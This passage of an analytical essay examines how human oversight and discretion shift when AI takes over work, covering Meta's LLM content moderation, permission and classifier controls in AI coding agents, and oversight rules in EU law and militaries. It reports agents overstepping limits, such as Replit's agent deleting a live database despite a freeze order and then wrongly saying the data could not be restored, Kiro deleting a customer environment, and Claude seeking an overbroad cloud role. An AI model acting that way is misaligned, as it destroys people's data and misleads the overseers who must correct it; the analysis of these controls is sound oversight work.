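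There is a decent case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said it could cut duplicated work, though she wanted people to check the systems. A reviewer who has read fifty requests to change the colour of a button may well be less alert for a more important one. But this argument holds only if the company keeps its experts and gives them the hard cases. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 on the grounds that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100.

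Meta's leadership deliberately gave this discretion to product teams. Michel Protti, then its chief privacy officer for product, wrote to staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams". Even an engineer who answers the questionnaire carelessly is using authority that leadership delegated. The European Union was a partial exception, where Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions about products and data.

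### Language models replace reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would move much of its moderation to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It would make the change in each area only after the new systems had consistently outperformed existing methods. The AI would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and finding scams, while people would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

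By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that people would once have handled, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates this to 2025, which would mean the shift was well under way before Meta announced it. Meta's goal was to automate at least 90% of requests for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents this as a plan for the vast majority of all content review, which is a much bigger claim. The Decoder reports that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, though the company gives quality as its reason.

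Meta's main evidence is that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing the rules and find 10% more violations. Changing the threshold for flagging posts usually improves one of these measures at the expense of the other, but the models do better on both. Using the models also spares people from looking at some horrible material. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, welcomed both possible benefits and urged Meta to publish its test results.

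The results matter because 13% is an average. A model could make far fewer mistakes in English and more in Arabic or Portuguese, and still make fewer overall. Its mistakes may also be more alike. If a hundred reviewers each misread jokes differently, most jokes stay up, but a model that misreads one popular joke could delete it everywhere within minutes. The 870 mistakes might then do more harm than the 1,000, for example if they all affect one party's supporters in the week before an election.

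Employees complained about much of this in a Guardian report in November 2026. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their accounts of models that miss nuance, especially outside English, and of "skeleton teams", some at half their former size. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Another said that getting help with a difficult case was now very hard "even if you know someone at Meta". Meta denied any political bias and said that people can appeal. The employees are anonymous, and some had watched colleagues lose their jobs, so they may be inclined to see the worst, but they also see individual cases that don't show up in averages.

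Some outside evidence suggests more mistakes, but it's weak. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the increase may just reflect the group becoming better known, and a count of takedowns doesn't measure how many were wrong.

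Two episodes in October 2026 are better documented. During Brazil's presidential election, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who went on to win, accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It cited, among other examples, an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions Bolsonaro's did not. Meta blamed technical errors and denied unequal treatment. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day.

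On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting and commenting. The next day he said security software had reacted to a Claude tool that was reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

Both episodes show how hard it can be to find out who or what made a decision. In one case, Meta changed its explanation overnight. In the other, Brazilian prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not properly explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Neither episode is clear evidence against the new language models, because a mistranslation is not a moderation decision and, by Meta's account, the No Kings suspension came from network security software.

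### Who decides without reviewers

Meta gave ordinary reviewers limited discretion. It told the Oversight Board that it had not let larger groups of reviewers make decisions that depend on context, because quality and consistency suffered. A reviewer who recognised a slur as a joke between friends might therefore have had to remove it anyway. According to The Decoder, Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions. If many of those decisions came from people who weren't allowed to consider context, the models may have learned to ignore context too, even if they can recognise the joke.

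The remaining discretion has mostly moved up to the people who choose the training examples, set the confidence levels and pick the model. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Two models are unlikely to agree on every borderline post, so the switch probably changed what some people could say on Facebook. Users could not have learned of this change from Meta's written rules, which the company had promised in March would stay the same.

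Automation at Meta removes junior staff who had a little room for judgement, whereas the tracking list in Gaza gave relatively junior officers an important control. Meta's reviewers sometimes used their judgement badly, as any large group of hurried people would. But a reviewer in São Paulo who saw the same harmless slogan disappear all morning could have told a supervisor, and with fewer reviewers, fewer people can notice such mistakes.

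Users then compete for human review. Meta told Brazil's electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This is sensible during an election, and it is also a new version of cross-check, covering two campaigns. Someone at Meta has to decide whether others, such as a candidate for mayor or a newspaper, get the same review.

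For everyone else, an appeal may not reach a person. Even before the 2026 shift, the Oversight Board described three cases in which users asked Meta to take down posts about the war in Gaza. Meta closed their appeals without human review after one of its automated tools assessed them. Meta has promised that people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but it has made no such promise for appeals over single posts.

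Aswad and colleagues want regular audits of how the models perform, and want people to correct the models by retraining them. The people making those corrections have to be able to tell when a model is wrong about a joke in Arabic or a slogan in Portuguese. Meta got that knowledge from its reviewers, many of them contractors, and the Financial Times reports that Meta is now laying off mainly contractors.

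## AI coding agents: developers who grant permissions

Automation at Meta took judgement away from the people who used to review posts, but AI coding agents have given software developers more of it, because the person using an agent often has to decide what it may do without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a project's files, write code and run commands on a developer's computer, often through the developer's own accounts. If the developer can delete a live website's database, the agent may be able to delete it too.

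### How the scaffold checks an action

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text. When it proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, the surrounding software, called the scaffold, runs the action, blocks it or prompts a person to decide. The scaffold then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. A long task can take hundreds of steps, so developers choose in advance which ones to review.

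Anthropic's Claude Code has six permission modes. Codex has two separate controls, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. A sandbox, an isolated environment enforced by the operating system, limits what the agent can access, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. Developers can combine several of the arrangements below.

| Arrangement | What the agent may do alone | Who decides about the rest |
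|---|---|---|
| Read-only or planning | Read files and propose changes | The developer, who accepts or rejects the plan |
| Prompt for each action | Read files and run harmless lookups | The developer, one action at a time |
| List of allowed commands | Anything that matches the list | The developer, or the scaffold refuses it |
| Isolated environment | Work inside the project folder, usually offline | The developer, when the agent needs to go further |
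| Automatic approval | Read files and edit the project | A second model |
| Full access | Almost everything | Nobody |

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked developers to approve most actions unless they chose otherwise. New terminal sessions now normally start with automatic approval, which Anthropic calls auto mode. OpenAI's Codex can also send requests to a reviewing model, but by default the user reviews them.

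In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the developer's own rules. It lets the agent read files and edit the project, and sends most other actions to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier runs a quick check that is tuned to block too much, then a slower check on whatever the first one flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for permission.

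Anthropic tested the two checks on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and the checks wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as permitted. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of changes to shared code, has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Under the current documentation, telling Claude that it can force-push isn't enough to lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action.

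### From one keypress to a live database

Suppose a junior developer is fixing a report that won't load. Claude asks to run a short test written in Python, a programming language, and she tells it not to ask about Python again. Claude can now run any Python program it writes in that project without asking her, including programs she has not anticipated.

Three weeks later, she asks the agent to remove duplicate customer records from a test database. The project folder also contains a password for the live database, left there by a colleague. The agent uses that password by mistake, and its program deletes thousands of real customer records. She sees no prompt because she has already granted permission. Her permission contributed to the loss, but so did the password left in the folder and someone's decision to let that account delete live records.

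In auto mode, Claude Code would have sent the program to the classifier despite her rule, because it suspends rules that broad. Those rules apply again when the developer switches back to approving actions by hand, so a developer who thinks of manual approval as the careful option may have less protection than she expects.

Other important choices take just as little effort. In Codex, the usual sandbox has no network access, but a single configuration line, given in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turns it on. In Claude Code, one of the answers to a proposed plan both approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode. A developer who is thinking about whether the plan makes sense also decides, with the same keypress, who will review the steps.

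Developers can also grant permissions on behalf of colleagues. A team can keep a settings file with its shared code, and Anthropic lets that file include rules about which commands an agent may run. The rules take effect for each colleague once they mark the folder as trusted. However, the shared file cannot start anyone's session in auto mode or with full access, so a developer cannot use it to grant that much access for the whole team.

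The first time a developer turns on full access, Claude Code shows a warning that requires them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. This makes it harder to claim later that nobody explained the risk. But unless an administrator has disabled the mode, a junior employee can accept the warning on a company laptop without the authority to take that risk for the company.

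### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier engineering article gave 93%. Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rates alone don't show that users are approving prompts without reading them.

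Suppose 5 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A developer who reads every command and refuses only those five approves 99.5%. A developer who refuses 3% at random approves 97% and stops, on average, 0.15 of the five. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether a developer is reading the commands or approving them out of habit.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Users evidently push back when they read carefully. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% is only weak evidence that they overlook danger.

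Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Readers can work out the full result from Anthropic's figures for how often testers and auto mode disagreed.

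| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

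The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a database disappeared. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better, though it is hard to say how much better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business users with auto mode complete about 25% more sets of changes.

It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

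### Learned trust or rubber-stamping

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns, up from 5% among people with around ten sessions.

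Anthropic interprets this as trust that users develop with experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's own staff had some reason to trust Claude more, since its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. Over the same period, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

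The sample is large, covering all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, but it comes from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software. Someone who signed up on the first day and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and many more cautious users may have stopped using it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Because Claude Code then asked for approval by default, some of the increase may just reflect people finding the setting that turns this off.

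Other figures are more consistent with fatigue. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point used full access or told Claude Code not to ask about shell commands again, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with full access. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks altogether.

Interruptions are also a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be reversed. Developers interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A developer watching an agent can steer it away from a bad design over ten minutes, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it.

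Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API looked irreversible. Experienced developers have probably learned, correctly, that they can fix most actions later, but they also get used to approving the irreversible ones without checking them. The same developer's quick approvals may therefore reflect both sound judgment and complacency.

Either reading supports having fewer prompts. In February, Anthropic cited learned trust to argue that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and in August it cited rubber-stamping to justify automatic approval. The evidence supports the view that requiring a click would achieve little, but it doesn't show who should be allowed to skip it. Anthropic has now made that choice for developers who never open the settings.

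### Replit: a ban the agent could ignore

The American company Replit runs a website where people describe an app and an AI agent builds it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with the agent and posted about it on X. He wrote that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

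The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what caused its earlier output. The agent's permissions explain more. Replit's platform connected the agent to the live database while it was still developing the app, so a mistake could destroy real records.

Lemkin had assigned the agent its task, but Replit's designers had built in the access. He was not a junior employee. He owned the project and had formal authority over the data, including the right to order a freeze, which he did. But he had too little real authority over the agent, because he could only type the order into the chat, and he complained that Replit had no way to enforce it.

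Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame Lemkin. He wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Masad confirmed the deletion.

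Claude Code still has a version of the same weakness. If a user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block the agent from sending code to the shared repository. But Claude Code doesn't store the message as a rule, and may lose it when condensing a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Kiro: a role with too much access

Responsibility for Amazon's outage is harder to assign to one person. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a customer system the previous December. According to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, a Reuters story about that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment",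 and a 13-hour interruption followed.

Amazon blamed "user error" and a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of access rights that a person or program can take on. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem.

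The agent therefore used the engineer's permissions. Amazon has not said who set up the role or who expected it to be narrower. If an administrator created the role, the engineer may have been using access that someone else granted by mistake. Calling the incident "user error" would then blame the nearest person, much as Elish predicts with the idea of the moral crumple zone.

The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so the engineer presumably either approved the deletion or had earlier turned off the prompts. Amazon's statements don't make clear which he did. If he approved it, we would need to know what the prompt showed him and how many others he had seen that day. If he had turned the prompts off, we would need to know whether anyone had allowed him to do that on a live system.

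Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. The role did determine how much damage was possible, and it would have allowed the deletion whoever requested it. But Amazon's argument is less convincing about the choice to delete. An engineer with a small repair to make might never have considered rebuilding the whole environment, so the agent affected how likely the damage was.

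The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a newspaper's report that the tools had the same permissions as the staff who ran them, and that no second person had to approve their changes. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A reviewer might have asked why the repair required a deletion. Narrowing the tool's permissions would have been more dependable, because the deletion would then have failed even if two tired people had approved it.

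Amazon and some of its employees disagree about the number of such outages. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in at least two. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false".

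Engineers were also under some pressure to use the tools. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. That target measures whether developers use AI, regardless of the results. Nothing published connects the target to the December outage.

A similar mistake nearly happened at Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to grant a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond what the user had requested. A person who saw only the role's name in a prompt might have approved it.

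### Senior approval for junior engineers

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

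Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The documents alone can't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment.

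The two accounts of the approval rule may both be accurate. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews. If this applied to every change, Amazon could require more approval from everyone and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. Alternatively, Treadwell may have proposed the narrower AI rule and then dropped it.

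The reported rule is appealing because a senior engineer is more likely to know that a harmless-looking change will break the checkout page. But AI tools increase the number of changes. If eight junior engineers each complete five AI-assisted changes a day, their senior colleague has 40 to review, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. His name will appear on the approvals, but he will have to skim, and the junior engineers will keep most of the real authority.

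It would also be hard to decide which changes count as AI-assisted. The engineer who followed the bad advice may have typed every line himself, so he might not have thought of his change that way. A requirement for two reviews on critical systems would have covered him regardless of his rank or where he got the idea. It would also have covered senior engineers, who can be given an overly broad role as easily as anyone else.

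### Settings that developers cannot loosen

An organisation can also take some of these choices away from individual developers. In Claude Code, an administrator can use what Anthropic calls managed settings to disable auto mode or full access, forbid the agent to read certain files, and make the program ignore every permission rule except the organisation's own. Managed settings override anything a developer sets, although a developer's stricter choice still applies for a few security settings.

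A guide on Mintlify lists the levels of settings, which run from strongest to weakest as follows.

| Level | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrator |
| Options given at launch | The developer, for one session |
| Local project settings | The developer, in one project |
| Shared project settings | Whoever can change the team's shared files |
| User settings | The developer, in every project |

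In the lower half of this order, a shared project file overrides a developer's own settings. Suppose a developer sets her default to manual approval, and a colleague with no authority over her sets the project file to accept edits automatically. Claude will then edit her files without prompting unless she notices and changes the mode.

Claude Code looks for managed settings first in those delivered over the internet from the organisation's account, then in policies that the IT department's device management software installs, and then in a file on the computer. On Windows, if the organisation has supplied none of these, it may use a registry entry that the user can edit.

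By default, Claude Code takes its policy only from the highest-priority source that contains any, apart from a few keys that it reads from all sources. For example, a security team might put a rule on every laptop that stops the agent from reading password files. If another administrator later sets a default model in the online console, Claude Code may take its policy from the console and ignore the laptop rule. It shows no warning, though its status page lists the sources it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

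Codex has a comparable control. OpenAI says it restricts its own staff with a requirements file that lists the permitted sandbox modes. Employees can choose read-only access or work inside the project folder, but they cannot choose full access. The company's network policy allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

These settings move the decision up to whoever controls the console. Anthropic tells staff on a company's Claude team account who can't open the settings page to ask an "Owner or Primary Owner" to make the change. That person can loosen the rules for thousands of developers at once, so the organisation still has to decide who may change the rules and who checks the changes.

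Managed settings also govern only the agent, so they can prevent Claude Code from running without checks but cannot fix a misconfigured role like the one at AWS. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. That review adds little unless the reviewer knows what the account can reach as well as what the command does.

Consumer agents often have no administrator. OpenAI's Dots, which Fortune described in December 2026 as personal agents that can send email and make purchases, act through whatever accounts the user connects. An employee who connects a work mailbox lets the agent write to customers in the company's name. The employer has to restrict the mailbox itself, because its rules for coding agents will not stop this.

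## Rules for who may change what

An employer that wants to control what an AI agent does with a work mailbox has to decide who may grant access to the mailbox. For their own automated systems, governments have mostly relied on a less specific rule that a person must oversee them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that contain some version of this rule. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

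### Why overseers miss mistakes

An office can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". The stricter policies assume that this person can tell when the algorithm is wrong, but Green found that most research suggests otherwise. People often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Explanations can make them trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces over-reliance but doesn't end it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants the tool had recommended releasing.

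Part of the problem is that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Courts have struggled with this too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it.

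Green also objects that oversight rules shift the blame from the people who choose a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief had chosen to use the system, but the detective got the blame, a position Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

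Newer evidence is more mixed. It suggests that human oversight can work, but an agency can't assume that it will. In the Colorado child protection trial, published in 2026, children probably came to less harm when staff could see a score. In Anthropic's experiment the same year, most testers approved a dangerous command. The Colorado staff discussed each family in a group, knew what the score left out and had practised disregarding the score, whereas the testers were clicking through one prompt after another.

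Green's remedy, which fits this evidence, would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would test this first with volunteers and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

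Green's proposal deals mainly with adopting a system, although Green also wants agencies to monitor the system afterwards. The Israeli army tested Lavender before general use and found it 90% accurate, but someone later lowered the threshold. An approval is poor evidence about a system whose settings have since changed, so an organisation also needs rules about who may change them.

### What armies require

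Armies already require more senior approval for some decisions when they expect more harm, as American forces did in the campaign against Islamic State. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that during the invasion of Iraq that year, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

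Limits like these apply to one strike at a time, so they don't cover the decision to put 1,200 people on a tracking list. They also depend on the estimate of civilian deaths. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, the estimate will be too low, and an officer may need less permission to destroy the school.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the weapons from design to use and requires senior officials to review some of them. Staff also need training in a system's limits "in realistic operational conditions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

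Breaking Defense reported a statement that no weapon had needed the senior review, but later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review, which it may do for "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

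The directive covers weapons, but the Maven software used in the Iran war proposes targets that people then attack with ordinary missiles. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could bring target lists under the directive. But a review of the software would not determine who may add names to a list on a particular night.

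A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter of the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would deal with any change that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement. Yearly reviews are a good idea for software that changes this fast, if the reviewers look at how staff actually use it.

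### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets public benefits. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Article 26* requires the organisation deploying a system to choose overseers with enough competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend any system it has reason to think is dangerous.

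Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
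| Already on the market, for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how the law divides responsibility for automation bias. The developer must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deploying organisation sets the workload and targets that can make it worse. Inspectors also need a way to check whether oversight works, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses. They can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but they would have to run a trial with deliberate errors to learn whether anyone would press it in time.

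The two articles deal mainly with the person who oversees the output and contain no rule on who may lower a threshold. A developer could partly address this by specifying a threshold in the instructions, which the deploying organisation must follow. But the Act doesn't cover military systems, and the Dutch fraud register FSV, which staff largely filled in themselves, might not count as AI.

Data protection law can apply earlier in the process. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

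The EU court disagreed and ruled that a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the score were not a decision, neither company would have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the ruling as settling a long dispute by treating Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent.

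In Austria, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the country's data protection authority reconstructed the process, found that nobody had been involved in the rejection, and in September 2025 restricted the credit agency's use of that customer's data.

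The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for an organisation to defend a score by pointing to the person who approves it. It might help a family whose benefits stop because of a high risk score, although a national law can authorise such a system if it includes safeguards. The ruling doesn't settle who may choose the cut-off, and it doesn't cover suspicions that staff enter by hand. The GDPR may also change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that member states have dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22 from a draft compromise, but the group's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in July.

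### Approval for the total effect

An organisation can fill some of these gaps with its own rules. For example, it can base approval on a decision's total effect. A clerk who stops payments of €800 a month to 300 families is making a decision worth €240,000 a month, even if the software shows it as 300 small ones. If clerks may decide alone on amounts up to €10,000 a month, someone more senior has to approve this decision.

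The rule has to count related choices together, or the clerk can split the list into 25 batches of 12. It could catch this by adding up all the choices one person makes within 30 days, or all those made for the same reason, such as choices about the customers of one childcare provider.

In Gaza, such a rule would have required someone more senior to approve the 1,200 names. It probably wouldn't have helped the 232 families in the Dutch CAF 11 case, because the head of the tax administration had already accepted the approach. Rules like this can bring a large decision to the leadership's attention, but the leadership may still approve it.

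### Change control for thresholds and prompts

Change control means that staff may alter a setting only with a recorded reason and a second person's approval. A request to lower a threshold also has to include the share of added flags that are correct, because the approver can't judge the change from overall precision alone. When the benefits office lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, overall precision fell to 30%, but only 80 of the 400 added flags, or 20%, were correct.

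The office can estimate beforehand what share of the newly flagged claims would be fraudulent. Staff check a random 100 claims with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, without stopping any payments. At ten minutes a claim, this takes about 17 hours. If 20 are fraudulent, the true share is probably between 12% and 28%. Ten minutes may not be enough to prove fraud, but even a rough check would show the approver that most of the newly flagged claimants are innocent.

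Prompts need a different test, in which the office runs the old and new wording on the same 300 cases and reads every case where the answer changed. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, this could have shown that Lavingia's "clarifications" mostly added contracts to the list, and it could have identified those contracts. The same test works when a company replaces one language model with another, which can change the results even if nobody edits the prompt.

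Change control would have done less at the humanities endowment, because a second signature helps only if the second person can refuse.

### Caps and second approvers

A daily cap limits how many changes one person can make before anyone else notices. With a cap of 50 additions, the officer in Gaza would have needed 24 days to add 1,200 names, or the help of 23 colleagues to add them in one day. A cap is simple to build and doesn't require anyone to judge a case.

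A daily cap works less well against steady pressure. In the override model by Pokharel and colleagues, a person with a limited budget saves it for the cases with the largest gains. An officer who cares about accuracy might likewise add only the 50 people with the strongest evidence against them. But if his superiors only count names, every name is worth the same to him, and he may treat the cap as a quota and add 50 people a day whether or not the evidence is good.

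An agency should limit how many people an employee can put under suspicion but let staff clear as many as the evidence supports, because a cap on corrections forces them to let some mistakes stand. The Dutch fraud register did nearly the opposite. Staff could upload entries in bulk, but only senior users could hide an entry.

Some changes should require a second person's approval. The AI Act requires a second check only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

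How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether they repeat the work. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad additions. If both check every case independently, together they miss 4%. If the second trusts the first and examines only a quarter of the cases, together they miss 16%, barely better than one reviewer. The second reviewer should therefore record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's. Green cites evidence that people also use algorithms better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

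### Who may stop, and who must sign

Junior staff can safely have more power to stop something than to start it. If the Minab analyst's note had suspended the target and then turned out to be wrong, the result would have been a delayed attack on an old, fixed site. Delay is riskier when the target is a missile launcher that may move within the hour, so an army could reasonably require a faster review of holds on urgent targets.

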